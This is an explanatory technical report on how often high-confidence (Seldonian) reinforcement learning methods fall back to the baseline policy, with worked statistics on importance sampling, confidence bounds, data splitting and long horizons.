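# How Often High-Confidence Policy Improvement Falls Back to the Existing Policy

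## What it means to fall back, and how it is measured

High-confidence policy improvement is a family of methods from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. These methods learn a new decision rule from a record of past decisions and their results. They release the new rule only if a statistical test shows, at a confidence level the user chooses, that it meets a required standard. The standard is usually that the new rule does no worse than the one already in use. If the test fails, the old rule stays in place. The methods suit settings where a bad rule is expensive or dangerous, such as advertising or insulin dosing.

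The protection requires extra data. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) warned in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* that their algorithms tend to need more data than ordinary reinforcement learning before they produce any improvement. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) still complained in *CSPI-MT* that existing methods revert to the old rule "too often". Measuring how often this happens requires some definitions.

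### A website and its adverts

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible choice (the action) in each situation (the state). For example, a website may use a policy to pick an advert for each visitor. The state might be the visitor's past clicks and the time since the last visit, and the actions are the adverts. Thomas and colleagues used a problem of this kind as one of their test cases in 2015, with data from a Fortune 20 company. The policy the site already runs is the *baseline policy*, which any new policy must match or beat. The baseline policy has to choose partly at random, because a log has no information about adverts the site never showed.

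A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, adverts and rewards for one visitor, from the first visit to the last. The reward here is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step after the first, then rescaled so that the worst possible total is 0 and the best is 1. With γ = 0.9, a visitor who comes three times and clicks only on the second visit contributes 0.9 out of a possible 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, a return of about 0.33. The performance of a policy π, written ρ(π), is its average return over all the visitors who might come.

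The learner gets a fixed dataset D of n trajectories, which the baseline produced, and cannot try out adverts itself. It must estimate what a different policy would have earned from visitors who saw the baseline's choices. It usually does this by importance sampling, which gives more weight to trajectories whose recorded choices the new policy would have favoured. An *unconstrained learner* stops there and returns the policy with the highest estimate, whatever the size of the dataset. With data from only fifty visitors, the highest estimate may be due more to luck than to a better choice of adverts.

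### The guarantee, and how to satisfy it by doing nothing

A high-confidence method promises that

Pr(ρ(returned policy) ≥ ρ₋) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the user picks the required level ρ₋ and the allowed error probability δ. The *confidence level* is 1 − δ, and a common choice is 95 per cent. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) carries the same definition over to recommendation systems and adds that the promise must hold however the user tunes the algorithm's settings.

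The probability is over datasets. Whether a given policy reaches ρ₋ is fixed, and the randomness comes from which visitors happened to come while the site was recording. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) explains that if one drew many complete datasets and ran the algorithm on each, at most about 100δ per cent of the results should break the requirement. The guarantee assumes that future visitors behave like past ones. Advertisers often retrain their policies daily because visitors' behavior changes, and in that case the guarantee is only approximate.

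The 2019 framework also lets the user replace performance with any measure of undesirable behaviour g. The algorithm a must then satisfy Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ. For an insulin dosing policy, g might be the increase in the prevalence of low blood sugar compared with the initial treatment. The website's requirement is the special case g(π) = ρ₋ − ρ(π). Algorithms that satisfy such constraints are called Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels.

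If ρ₋ is the baseline's own performance, an algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the baseline satisfies the guarantee with certainty, for every δ and every dataset size, but it never increases the website's clicks. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this about their own framework, which allows an algorithm to answer *No Solution Found* (NSF) and defines that answer as satisfying the constraint. They note that an algorithm which always answers NSF is "trivially Seldonian". The designer then has to find one that gives this answer less often. Two algorithms can hold the same guarantee at the same δ and still differ widely in how often they improve the website.

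Treating NSF as safe makes sense where a working rule already exists. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adopts this convention for language models and leaves the practitioner to decide whether to return to a base model. The convention fits badly where someone must make a new decision anyway. It also has a small flaw, because nobody knows the baseline's performance exactly. The 2015 experiments set ρ₋ to an estimate of that performance. If the estimate is too high, the baseline itself misses the required level, and keeping it counts as safe only by convention. Cho and colleagues avoid this problem by testing the difference between the two policies, which requires no fixed number for the baseline.

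### Split, choose, test once

Most methods that can return NSF follow the same procedure. The algorithm first divides the data into a small training part and a larger test part, one fifth and four fifths in the 2015 paper. It uses the training part to search for a *candidate policy*, the one it predicts will perform best among those likely to pass the safety test. The *safety test* then uses only the test part to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance. If the bound reaches ρ₋, the algorithm releases the candidate. Otherwise it returns NSF, and the baseline stays in use.

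A single test wrongly clears a bad policy with probability at most δ, but an algorithm that tested two policies on the same data and released whichever passed could err with probability up to 2δ. Searching over thousands of policies this way would leave no useful guarantee, so the search for a candidate must not use the test data. Some later methods do test several candidates, but they make each test stricter. For example, *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides δ by the number of candidates.

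Some fallbacks are likely from the start because the algorithm tests only one candidate, which it picks using a fifth of the data. Cho and colleagues observe that in noisy problems with small effects this choice is unstable and often leads to a failed test. A better policy may well exist, and the larger part of the data might even have been enough to confirm it, but the algorithm tested a different one.

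### Falling back for everyone or for some

NSF applies to the whole policy. If the candidate fails, the baseline keeps choosing adverts for every visitor, even the kinds of visitor for whom the log has plenty of data. With *state-wise fallback*, the method copies the baseline only for state-action pairs with too little data and optimises elsewhere. On the website, the new rule might choose adverts for returning visitors, of whom the log holds thousands, while the baseline still chooses them for a rare kind of visitor.

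*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, 2016) takes a similar approach, interleaving an improved policy with the baseline according to the error at each state. Baseline bootstrapping also works state by state, but its guarantee is slightly different. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) restates it: with probability 1 − δ, the new policy falls short of the baseline by no more than a tolerance ζ.

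The share of visits on which the method copies the baseline measures this second kind of fallback better than a count of runs does. A state-wise method returns the baseline unchanged only if it finds nothing to change in any state, so it may change the policy in every run and still follow the baseline on nine visits in ten.

Some methods can fall back both for individual people and for the whole policy. Sawarni and colleagues let the learner abstain on individual people, use the baseline's choice for them, and then run a safety test on the combined policy. One version of the 2015 algorithm searches only among mixtures of a new policy with the initial one, and sets the proportions by cross-validation on the training data. If the initial policy shows an advert with probability 0.4, an even mixture can lower that probability to no less than 0.2 or raise it to no more than 0.7. A released policy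 can therefore be mostly the old one, so a release does not show how much has changed.

### Counting runs

For whole-policy methods, fallback is naturally measured by the *fallback rate* F, the share of repeated runs, each on a fresh dataset of a given size, that end in NSF or return the baseline unchanged. The *solution rate* is 1 − F. Two other rates depend on the released policy's true performance. The *failure rate* is the share of runs that release a policy that breaks the requirement, and the *improvement rate* is the share that release a policy better than the baseline. Names vary in the literature. Cho and colleagues plot a "pass rate", and Sawarni and colleagues use "mistake rate" for the share of runs that return a policy worse than the baseline.

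Suppose the website could replay its history 1,000 times, with 500 visitors in each replay and δ = 0.05. Say 600 runs end in NSF, 370 release a better policy and 30 release a worse one. The fallback rate F is 0.60, the improvement rate is 0.37 and the failure rate is 0.03, which is below δ, so the guarantee holds. But 30 of the 400 released policies, or 7.5 per cent, are worse than the baseline. The guarantee limits bad releases as a share of all runs, and their share among releases can be as large as δ/(1 − F). With δ = 0.05 and F = 0.95, every released policy could be worse than the baseline and the guarantee would still hold. This is a worst case, since actual tests often err much less than δ allows, but it is a reason to report the fallback rate next to any failure rate.

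Falling back is correct when no available policy beats the baseline, and the fallback rate F should then stay near 1 however much data arrives. Cho and colleagues built one of their simulations this way to check how often their tests would approve a policy worse than the baseline. Contradictory requirements also keep F near 1, because no policy can satisfy them all. F measures lost opportunity only where a better policy exists, and outside a simulation one rarely knows that in advance.

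### The three curves

A UMass tutorial on Seldonian algorithms raises two questions, how much data an algorithm needs before it frequently returns solutions and how often it behaves undesirably. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview*, part of the documentation for a software library that runs such experiments, prescribes three standard plots to answer them, showing performance, solution rate and failure rate against the amount of data.

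To draw them, the software runs the algorithm many times at each of several dataset sizes. By default it uses ten sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from a thousandth of the original dataset to all of it. For reinforcement learning, the library generates new trajectories for each run with the policy that produced the original data. For prediction problems, it resamples the original dataset with replacement. Computing the solution rate only requires counting. Computing performance and failure rate requires the true value of each released policy, which is available from a simulator but not from a company's log. A researcher with only one real dataset has to treat it as the whole population and resample from it.

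The number of runs limits the precision of the curves. A fallback rate near one half has a standard error of about 0.16 after 10 runs, 0.05 after 100 and 0.016 after 1,000. The documentation's demonstration uses five runs per size, which is enough to show the file format, but the solution rate can change only in steps of 0.2.

*Seldonian Toolkit*, by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, gives a worked example that uses synthetic house prices and requires similar accuracy in two zip codes. With fewer than about 1,000 data points, the Seldonian algorithm returned no solutions, while ordinary linear regression returned a model at every data size, though a very inaccurate one when there were few data. The Seldonian performance curve is blank over that range because the library does not evaluate performance for runs that end in NSF (No Solution Found), so the curve shows average performance over released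 solutions only.

### Why a mean-performance curve hides the fallback rate

Many papers print a single curve of mean performance and no solution rate. In the 2015 paper this mean covers all runs, and a run that ends in NSF counts at the performance of the initial policy. Writing r for the mean performance of the released policies,

mean = F × baseline + (1 − F) × r, and therefore F = (r − mean) / (r − baseline).

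The curve supplies the mean, and usually the baseline can be found on the same plot. It does not supply r. Take a baseline of 0.2 and an observed mean of 0.6, which is about what Thomas and colleagues report for two of their tests on Mountain Car, a standard simulated driving task, with 200 trajectories. (The 0.2 is a round figure for illustration.) The fallback rate then depends entirely on what one assumes about the released policies:

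| Mean performance of released policies (r) | Implied fallback rate (F) |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 |

Because returns cannot exceed 1, the curve rules out a fallback rate above one half. But it cannot distinguish an algorithm that always releases a mediocre policy from one that releases an optimal policy half the time, a difference that matters greatly to the website's owner.

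A reader can safely infer only F = 1 from the curve. When the mean exactly equals the baseline, the algorithm has almost certainly never changed the policy, since policies that pass a safety test should on average be better than the baseline. The 2015 paper confirms this for its most cautious test, which never changed the Mountain Car policy at 50 trajectories. A mean equal to the best attainable performance would mean that F = 0, but a reader can infer this only if they know what the best attainable performance is.

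Average gains over the baseline have the same defect. Cho and colleagues calculate "expected improvement" as (1 − F)(r − baseline), so rare large gains and frequent small ones can give the same figure. They also report the pass rate alongside it. In their 2019 diabetes experiment, Thomas and colleagues plotted the probability that the policy changed separately from the average performance of the changed policies.

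The choice of average also affects the comparison with learners that give no guarantee. The *matching size* is the smallest dataset at which a high-confidence method's mean performance catches up with the unconstrained learner's after being lower at smaller sizes. This mean must include the runs that fall back. Suppose that at some size the released policies average 0.7, the unconstrained learner also averages 0.7, the baseline is 0.2 and F is 0.2. The two methods would look equal in a plot of released policies alone, but the high-confidence method's mean over all runs is 0.6, so it needs more data to catch up. On very small datasets, the high-confidence method may be ahead, because it keeps the baseline while an unconstrained learner can do worse than the baseline. The curves then cross twice as the dataset grows, and the matching size is the second crossing.

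## Statistical theory: what makes a safety test fail

A safety test compares a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance with the required level ρ₋. The bound is an estimate of that performance minus a margin for error, so a test can fail because the candidate is hardly better than the baseline or because the margin is wide. The margin narrows with more test data and widens when the data are noisier or when the method assumes nothing about the shape of the noise. The noise is unusually bad in reinforcement learning because all the data come from the baseline, while the test is about a different policy.

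### Importance-weighted returns

To estimate what a new policy πₑ would have earned, Thomas and colleagues take each trajectory τ that the baseline π_b produced and multiply its return R(τ) by an importance weight:

importance-weighted return = R(τ) × [πₑ(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [πₑ(a_T|s_T) / π_b(a_T|s_T)].

Each of the T decisions has one ratio, which compares how likely the two policies were to make the recorded choice. The average over many trajectories is an unbiased estimate of πₑ's performance if the baseline has some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. If the baseline never takes some of those actions, the estimate is too low on average, and the algorithm falls back to the baseline more often than it should.

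Suppose the website has two adverts, A and B. The baseline shows A with probability 0.2 and the new policy shows it with probability 0.6. A visit on which the visitor saw A then contributes a ratio of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and a visit with B contributes 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. For visitors who come three times, the weights are:

| Times the visitor saw A | Share of visitors | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.2% | 0.125 |
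| 1 | 38.4% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 9.6% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 27 |

The weights average exactly 1, but nine visitors in ten have a weight below 1. The 0.8 per cent who saw A every time account for 22 per cent of the total weight, and a log of 100 visitors has a 45 per cent chance of containing none of them. This distribution has a heavy upper tail, meaning that most values are small and a few very large ones make up much of the mean. In his dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) plotted a histogram of the weighted returns of 500,000 trajectories from a small gridworld, and 357,160 of them fell in the first column.

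This tail causes many of the fallbacks on small datasets. A typical small log lacks the rare visitors with large weights, so the estimate is too low. When a log does contain one, the estimate jumps, but so does the measured spread, which widens the margin. The lower bound stays low in both cases. This kind of test is more dangerous when the requirement caps a harm, such as low blood sugar. A log that lacks the heavily weighted bad outcomes makes the new policy look safer than it is, so the same tail can let a policy that violates the requirement pass.

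The range of possible values becomes enormous with more decisions. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) gives the example of a baseline that takes every action with probability just above 0.1. Over ten steps, the largest possible weighted return is around 10¹⁰, although ordinary returns lie between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, the textbook bound for averages of bounded quantities, has a margin proportional to this range. Reducing that margin to 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence would require about 6 × 10²² trajectories.

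### Three lower bounds and what they assume

The 2015 paper compares three ways to compute a lower bound from m weighted returns. One is a *concentration inequality* with truncation. It replaces every value above a threshold c with c itself. Truncation can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the truncated mean is also a lower bound on the true one. If s is the standard deviation of the truncated values, the bound is

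truncated mean − s·√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) − 7c·ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1)).

The algorithm uses a twentieth of the values to choose c and computes the bound from the rest. The bound requires only that the values are independent, have the same mean and are never negative. Returns were rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 partly to meet the last condition.

*Student's t-test* gives the bound

mean − t·s/√m,

where s is now the standard deviation of the untruncated values and t is a percentile of Student's distribution, about 1.65 for δ = 0.05 and large m. It assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution. The central limit theorem makes this a good approximation for large m, but a heavy tail delays the point at which m is large enough.

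The *BCa bootstrap* ("bias-corrected and accelerated") draws 2,000 new samples from the data with replacement, computes the mean of each, and takes the bound from the low end of those means after correcting for bias and skew. It does not assume normality, but it does assume that the data resemble the population they came from, because if the log contains no visitor with weight 27, none of the new samples will either.

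Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *safe* if it uses the concentration inequality and *semi-safe* if it uses the t-test or BCa, both of which rest on assumptions they describe as false but reasonable. To see how much the false assumptions matter, they drew samples from a gamma distribution, which is skewed and which they chose because it resembles weighted returns. They computed a 95 per cent lower bound from each sample and counted how often it exceeded the true mean, an error that a correct method should make at most 5 per cent of the time. Sample sizes ran from 20 to 2,000, with 100,000 trials. The bound from the concentration inequality never exceeded the true mean. The t-test's error rate was below 5 per cent on small samples and approached 5 per cent as they grew, while BCa's stayed near 5 per cent throughout. When Thomas repeated the check in his dissertation with a million trials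 and samples as small as five, BCa's error rate was slightly above 5 per cent.

A method that is allowed to err 5 per cent of the time but never does is setting its bound far too low, so it will reject candidates that deserve release and fall back too often. The check is also fairly mild, because the gamma distribution it uses has a skewness of only about 1.4. A log in which one trajectory in 1,024 has a weight of 1,024 and the rest have a weight of zero has a skewness of about 32. Good performance on the gamma distribution is therefore weak evidence of good performance on such a log.

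*Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) rejects the t-test because the variance must also be estimated from weighted data, which adds uncertainty, and rejects Hoeffding's inequality because the weights may have no maximum. It builds its bound from Cantelli's inequality, which requires only a finite variance. At δ = 0.05, Cantelli's inequality subtracts 4.4 standard errors where the t-test subtracts 1.65, so it needs about seven times as much data for the same margin. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) instead changes the estimator, dividing by the sum of the weights. This keeps the variance low even when the weights have moderately heavy tails, and it avoids the need to choose a truncation level, which the paper considers a hard problem with no good practical solution.

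### The chance that a fixed candidate passes

A normal approximation shows how the sources of failure combine. Take a candidate whose true performance exceeds ρ₋ by Δ, and let σ be the standard deviation of its weighted returns. The average of m test trajectories is then roughly normal, with mean ρ₋ + Δ and standard deviation σ/√m. The test subtracts zσ/√m, where z is the normal percentile for the chosen confidence (1.645 for 95 per cent), and passes the candidate if the result is at least ρ₋. That happens if the average exceeds ρ₋ by zσ/√m or more, so

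probability of passing = Φ(√m·Δ/σ − z),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The fallback rate is one minus this.

Suppose a new advert policy raises average return by 0.05, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, and the algorithm reserves four fifths of the data for the test. The table shows the resulting fallback rates, along with rough figures for the concentration inequality in a very favourable case, where c = 1 and truncation removes nothing.

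| Trajectories in the log | Of which in the test | Fallback, t-test | Fallback, concentration inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 77% | over 99% |
| 500 | 400 | 36% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 12% | 69% |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | under 1% | 20% |

The concentration inequality does worse than the t-test for two reasons. Its second term subtracts 2.7 standard errors, while the t-test subtracts 1.65. Its third term, 7c·ln(2/δ)/(3(m − 1)), depends only on the threshold c and the amount of data. With 40 test trajectories and c = 1, it subtracts 0.22, more than four times the gain in this example, before any allowance for noise. The third term shrinks quickly, to about 0.01 at m = 800, but it grows in proportion to c, and weighted returns usually call for a threshold well above 1. This penalty explains the observation in Jiang and Li (2015), *Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*,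 that people find strict intervals too pessimistic in practice and use normal approximations. A low published fallback rate often depends on using such an approximation.

The amount of data needed for a given fallback rate grows with (σ/Δ)². In the example, the t-test's fallback rate reaches one half at about 340 trajectories. Halving the gain from 0.05 to 0.025 would raise that number to about 1,350, as would doubling σ. Requiring stricter confidence has a smaller effect. With 500 trajectories, going from 95 to 99 per cent confidence raises the fallback rate from 36 to 63 per cent.

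When Δ = 0, the formula reduces to Φ(−z) = δ for every m. At δ = 0.05, a candidate exactly as good as the baseline fails the test 95 per cent of the time, however much data the site collects. A worse candidate passes with probability below δ, and that probability falls as data accumulate. With 400 test trajectories, a candidate worse by 0.01 passes about 2 per cent of the time, and one worse by 0.05 almost never does. An algorithm's failure rate, meaning how often it accepts a worse policy, reaches the permitted δ only if it keeps proposing candidates that are barely worse than the baseline, so observed failure rates are often far below δ.

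Δ varies from run to run because the training data determine which candidate the algorithm proposes. In the algorithm of Thomas and colleagues, the search uses the training data to predict whether a policy will pass the safety test. If it predicts that none will pass, it still proposes the one with the highest predicted bound. With few training trajectories, the search overfits and finds a policy that appears to perform exceptionally well and pass easily, but fails on fresh data. Suppose that half of all runs propose a candidate with the gain of 0.05 and half propose one with no gain. At 1,000 trajectories, the overall fallback rate is then about 53 per cent, compared with 12 per cent if every candidate had the gain. Adding test data alone could never bring the rate below 47 per cent, because the candidates with no gain would still almost always fail.

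A candidate policy is even more likely to fail when it must meet several requirements at once. *SNPL* (2025) extends the 2015 test to policies that must do well on several outcomes, and returns the baseline if any lower bound falls below zero. If there are three outcomes with independent estimates, each with the gain and spread of the example, a candidate at 1,000 trajectories passes each test with probability 0.88 and all three with probability 0.69. The fallback rate is then 31 per cent, and it rises to about 56 per cent if the method also divides δ equally among the three bounds.

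### Why the solution rate can stop short of 100 per cent

According to the formula, any candidate with a fixed positive margin will pass given enough data. But some algorithms choose candidates whose margin shrinks as the data grow, and their solution rate may level off.

A safety test can fail when performance and the constraint conflict. UMass Amherst's *Candidate Selection*, a page of a tutorial on Seldonian algorithms, describes how its algorithm scores possible solutions. A solution predicted to fail the safety test scores below −100,000, while one predicted to pass is scored on performance alone, with no bonus for a larger margin of safety. When better performance means coming closer to breaking the constraint, the optimiser therefore picks a solution that is predicted only just to pass.

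The algorithm doubles the width of the confidence interval when it predicts the test result, because predictions from the training data tend to be over-confident. UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* calls this step "a hack". The following derivation estimates how the doubling affects the solution rate. It is this report's own approximation, not a published result.

A solution is safe if its constraint value g is at or below zero, and σ is the standard deviation of a single estimate of g. The search uses n₁ data points and the safety test uses m others.

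1. The optimiser stops at the edge of the doubled interval, where the training estimate of g equals −2zσ/√m.
2. The true value of g is this estimate plus a training error with standard deviation σ/√n₁.
3. The safety test sees the true value plus an error of its own, with standard deviation σ/√m, and adds zσ/√m to obtain an upper bound. It passes the candidate if the bound is zero or less.
4. The candidate therefore passes if the two errors together come to no more than zσ/√m.

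The combined error has standard deviation σ·√(1/n₁ + 1/m). Dividing by it gives

probability of passing = Φ(z / √(1 + m/n₁)).

The formula depends on m and n₁ only through their ratio. When the dataset grows at a fixed split, the candidate's safety margin and the errors both shrink as 1/√m, so their ratio stays the same and more data do not help. UMass Amherst's *Safety Test* assigns 40 per cent of the data to the search and 60 per cent to the test. For that split and δ = 0.1, the formula gives a solution rate of 79 per cent, and the measured rate in UMass Amherst's *Plotting* settles at around 80 per cent.

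That agreement is encouraging, but the derivation assumes normal errors, one binding constraint and an optimiser that reaches the edge exactly. It also ignores overfitting. A search over many solutions favours those that, by chance, look better on the training data than they are, which would lower the solution rate further. Overfitting should be slight in the tutorial's model, which has only two parameters, but a large policy trained on few data could have a much lower solution rate than the formula suggests.

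Without the doubling, the formula gives a solution rate of one half for any δ and any split, because the optimiser leaves no allowance for error. With the doubling, the rate levels off at no more than 1 − δ. Because the search keeps a margin proportional to z, a stricter δ raises this plateau, although it lowers the solution rate on small datasets. At the 40/60 split, tightening δ from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise the plateau from 79 to 93 per cent.

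None of this applies when the best-performing solution satisfies the constraint with a margin, called slack. If that solution has g = −0.05, optimising performance doesn't push the candidate to the constraint's boundary. The margin stays at 0.05 while the errors shrink, so the solution rate goes to 1, as it does for the fixed candidate. Tests against the baseline's performance usually have slack because the objective and the requirement are the same quantity, so a search for higher returns moves the candidate away from ρ₋. A plateau is more likely when the requirement concerns something else, such as fairness or low blood sugar, and limits how well the policy can perform.

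### When the solution rate must reach one

Algorithm designers can rule out a plateau in the solution rate. UMass Amherst researchers proved that the solution rate of a closely related algorithm tends to 1 as the amount of data tends to infinity, if some solution satisfies every constraint strictly (gᵢ < 0 for all i). They call such an algorithm *consistent*. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) sets the same goal for a later classification algorithm.

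The theorem requires the reward estimates and confidence intervals to converge to the true values. The constraint must be a continuous function of the quantities the algorithm estimates, and the scores of neighbouring solutions must not differ too sharply, except at certain boundaries. The search must also find the best-scoring candidate, which is a strong assumption for a large model. Finally, at least one solution must satisfy the constraint by more than a fixed margin ξ that the designer builds into the algorithm.

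The last condition prevents the levelling-off. The algorithm in the proof searches for candidates that clear the constraint by ξ, and with enough data its candidate is almost certain to be at least ξ/2 inside the boundary. That distance does not shrink as m grows, so the safety test eventually passes the candidate, though this may take a lot of data. If ξ/2 is 0.01, σ is 0.5 and δ is 0.05, a candidate exactly that far inside the boundary needs about 27,000 test points to pass 95 per cent of the time. A larger ξ would reduce this number but also exclude the best-performing solutions near the boundary.

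UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics* lists consistency as an open problem for the tutorial's own algorithm, which has no such fixed margin. The approximation above suggests that the algorithm is not consistent when optimizing performance pushes the candidate to the edge of the safe region, because the solution rate stops near 80 per cent even though strictly safe solutions exist in the tutorial's problem. Neither the approximation nor a finite experiment can prove whether the algorithm is consistent. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about a related test, which also picks a candidate on one part of the data and checks it on another. That test has the correct error rate in large samples under regularity conditions, but the proof that it eventually detects a possible improvement needs a further assumption about how the candidate is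 chosen.

### Dividing the data

For a candidate with a fixed gain, a larger test set always helps. In the advert example with 500 trajectories, moving from four fifths in the test to three fifths raises the fallback rate from 36 to 47 per cent. For a candidate at the edge of a constraint, the large-sample formula favours a larger search set:

| Share of data for the search | Eventual solution rate, δ = 0.1 | Eventual solution rate, δ = 0.05 |
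|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72% | 77% |
| 40% | 79% | 85% |
| 50% | 82% | 88% |
| 80% | 87% | 93% |

A larger search set also makes a good candidate more likely, and no general formula quantifies that benefit. UMass Amherst calls its 40/60 split arbitrary and suggests treating the choice as a stopping problem, in which data moves from the test set to the search set until the loss of test data outweighs the improvement in the candidate. Most methods fix the fraction in advance, as *SNPL* does for its data-splitting baseline.

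According to UMass Amherst, the next attempt after an NSF must run its safety test on entirely new data. Suppose the website tests a candidate on 400 trajectories and, if it fails, tests it again on 400 new ones. The candidate's chance of passing at least once is 87 per cent, almost the same as the 88 per cent from a single test on all 800. But two tests at δ = 0.05 allow a total error probability of up to 10 per cent. Keeping the total at 5 per cent would require stricter tests, so a site that tests early and repeatedly needs more data than one that waits.

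### Long sequences of decisions

The spread σ grows, sometimes exponentially, with the horizon H, the number of decisions in a trajectory. In the website example, the average squared ratio for one visit is 0.2 × 3² + 0.8 × 0.5² = 2. Over H visits the average squared weight is 2^H, so the variance of the weight is 2^H − 1. That is 7 for three visits, 1,023 for ten and about a million for twenty. The data needed for a given fallback rate grow with σ², so each extra visit roughly doubles the amount needed if the gain and the size of the returns stay the same.

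*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) proved that the number of trajectories importance sampling needs can grow as 2^H, where H is the number of steps in a trajectory. In its example, there are two actions at each step, and the only reward is 1 for choosing the first action at all H steps. The baseline chooses at random, and the new policy always takes the first action. On average, one logged trajectory in 2^H earns the reward, with an importance weight of 2^H, and the others contribute nothing to the estimate. With n trajectories, the variance of the estimate is (2^H − 1)/n.

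In this example, a t-test at 95 per cent confidence can pass the new policy only if the test data contain at least three successful trajectories, because with one or two the margin exceeds the estimate. The fallback rate therefore stays above one half until the test set has about 2,700 trajectories for H = 10, or about 2.8 million for H = 20. Yet the new policy always succeeds, while the baseline succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts at H = 10 and about once in a million at H = 20. A very large true gain does not prevent fallback when the logged data rarely contain the behaviour that produces it.

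Guo and colleagues proved a similar result for weighted importance sampling, a biased variant with lower variance. In their example, the estimate is 0 until the first successful trajectory appears and exactly 1 from then on. The wait for that first success still grows as 2^H.

These are worst cases, and the number of decisions on which the two policies differ matters more than the length of the trajectory. If the new policy changes what visitors see on only one visit, the ratios for all the other visits equal 1. Guo and colleagues apply this to policies built from *options*, which are fixed routines lasting several steps. If every option lasts at least J steps and the new policy changes only the choice among options, the worst-case growth falls from 2^H to 2^(H/J). With H = 20 and J = 4, it falls from about a million to 32. In a simulated taxi task with noisy observations, policies built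 from two- or three-step options had estimation errors about ten times smaller than policies that chose every step separately.

Long horizons are hard to avoid in some applications where people want a safety test. Guo and colleagues point out that a person's successive days of insulin treatment, or visits to a website, are not independent, because morning blood sugar depends on the night before, and someone who ignored an advert yesterday may be less likely to click it today. Treating a person's whole history as one trajectory restores independence but multiplies the horizon. Their algorithm drops the older ratios when these appear unrelated to later rewards. On a small artificial problem with fifty linked episodes, it cut the squared error at least tenfold compared with four standard estimators. But dropping a ratio that matters biases the estimate, so a safety test that used this algorithm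 would lose its exact guarantee.

The doubly robust estimator of Jiang and Li lowers the variance without adding bias. It starts from an environment model's predictions and uses the importance weights only to correct the model's errors. If the model is good, the large weights multiply small errors instead of whole returns. In their experiments, this let the learner deploy good policies more often at the same level of safety. The weights still multiply randomness that the model cannot predict, so long horizons remain a problem in noisy environments.

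A simpler remedy is to propose a smaller change. An even mixture of the two advert policies shows A with probability 0.4, which gives ratios of 2 and 0.75 and an average squared ratio of 1.25. Over ten visits, the variance of the weight is then about 8 instead of 1,023. If the mixture keeps about half the gain, the smaller Δ multiplies the data needed by four, but the lower variance divides it by more than a hundred. The mixture therefore needs roughly a thirtieth as much data to pass. Thomas and colleagues introduced the mixed policies in the 2015 algorithm to protect against overfitting, but those policies also benefit from this reduction in the data needed.

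## Simulated control tasks with a held-out safety test

Thomas and colleagues tested their 2015 algorithm on two simulated control tasks, where they could measure any policy's true performance by running it thousands of times. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In the other task, a player starts in the top left corner of a 4 × 4 grid, moves up, down, left or right, and loses a point per step until reaching the bottom right corner or taking ten steps. With the hand-made initial policy, the player usually reaches the corner in time, but the policy's performance is only 0.22 on the 0-to-1 scale. In both tasks, δ was 0.05 and ρ₋ was an estimate of the initial policy's performance. Much better policies exist for both tasks, so the algorithm misses a possible improvement whenever it falls back to the initial policy.

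### How the search overfits

From a log of 50 trajectories, the algorithm uses 10 to search for a policy and holds out 40 for the safety test. For each policy it considers, it computes the importance-weighted returns of the 10 training trajectories and predicts the lower bound that 40 test trajectories would give. The policy's score is its estimated performance if the predicted bound reaches ρ₋, and the predicted bound otherwise. CMA-ES, an evolutionary optimiser, searches for the policy with the highest score.

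The prediction takes its mean and standard deviation from 10 trajectories but computes its margin with a sample size of 40, so a single lucky trajectory can raise the predicted bound above ρ₋. Suppose ρ₋ is 0.2, and a policy gives one training trajectory a weighted return of X and the other nine almost nothing. The mean is then X/10 and the standard deviation is 0.32X. A t-test on 40 trajectories subtracts 0.084X from the mean, leaving a predicted bound of 0.016X, which exceeds 0.2 when X is above about 13. A policy can produce an X this large by doubling the probability of the recorded action at four steps of a trajectory whose return was 0.9, since 2⁴ × 0.9 = 14.4.

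The performance estimate has the same weakness. The algorithm computes it by weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights, so the estimate for this policy is close to 0.9. The search has found a policy that copies one good run, and its predicted performance is high enough, and its predicted bound safe enough, to pass the test. The 40 test trajectories probably contain nothing like that run, so their weights are small, the bound is low, and the algorithm returns NSF.

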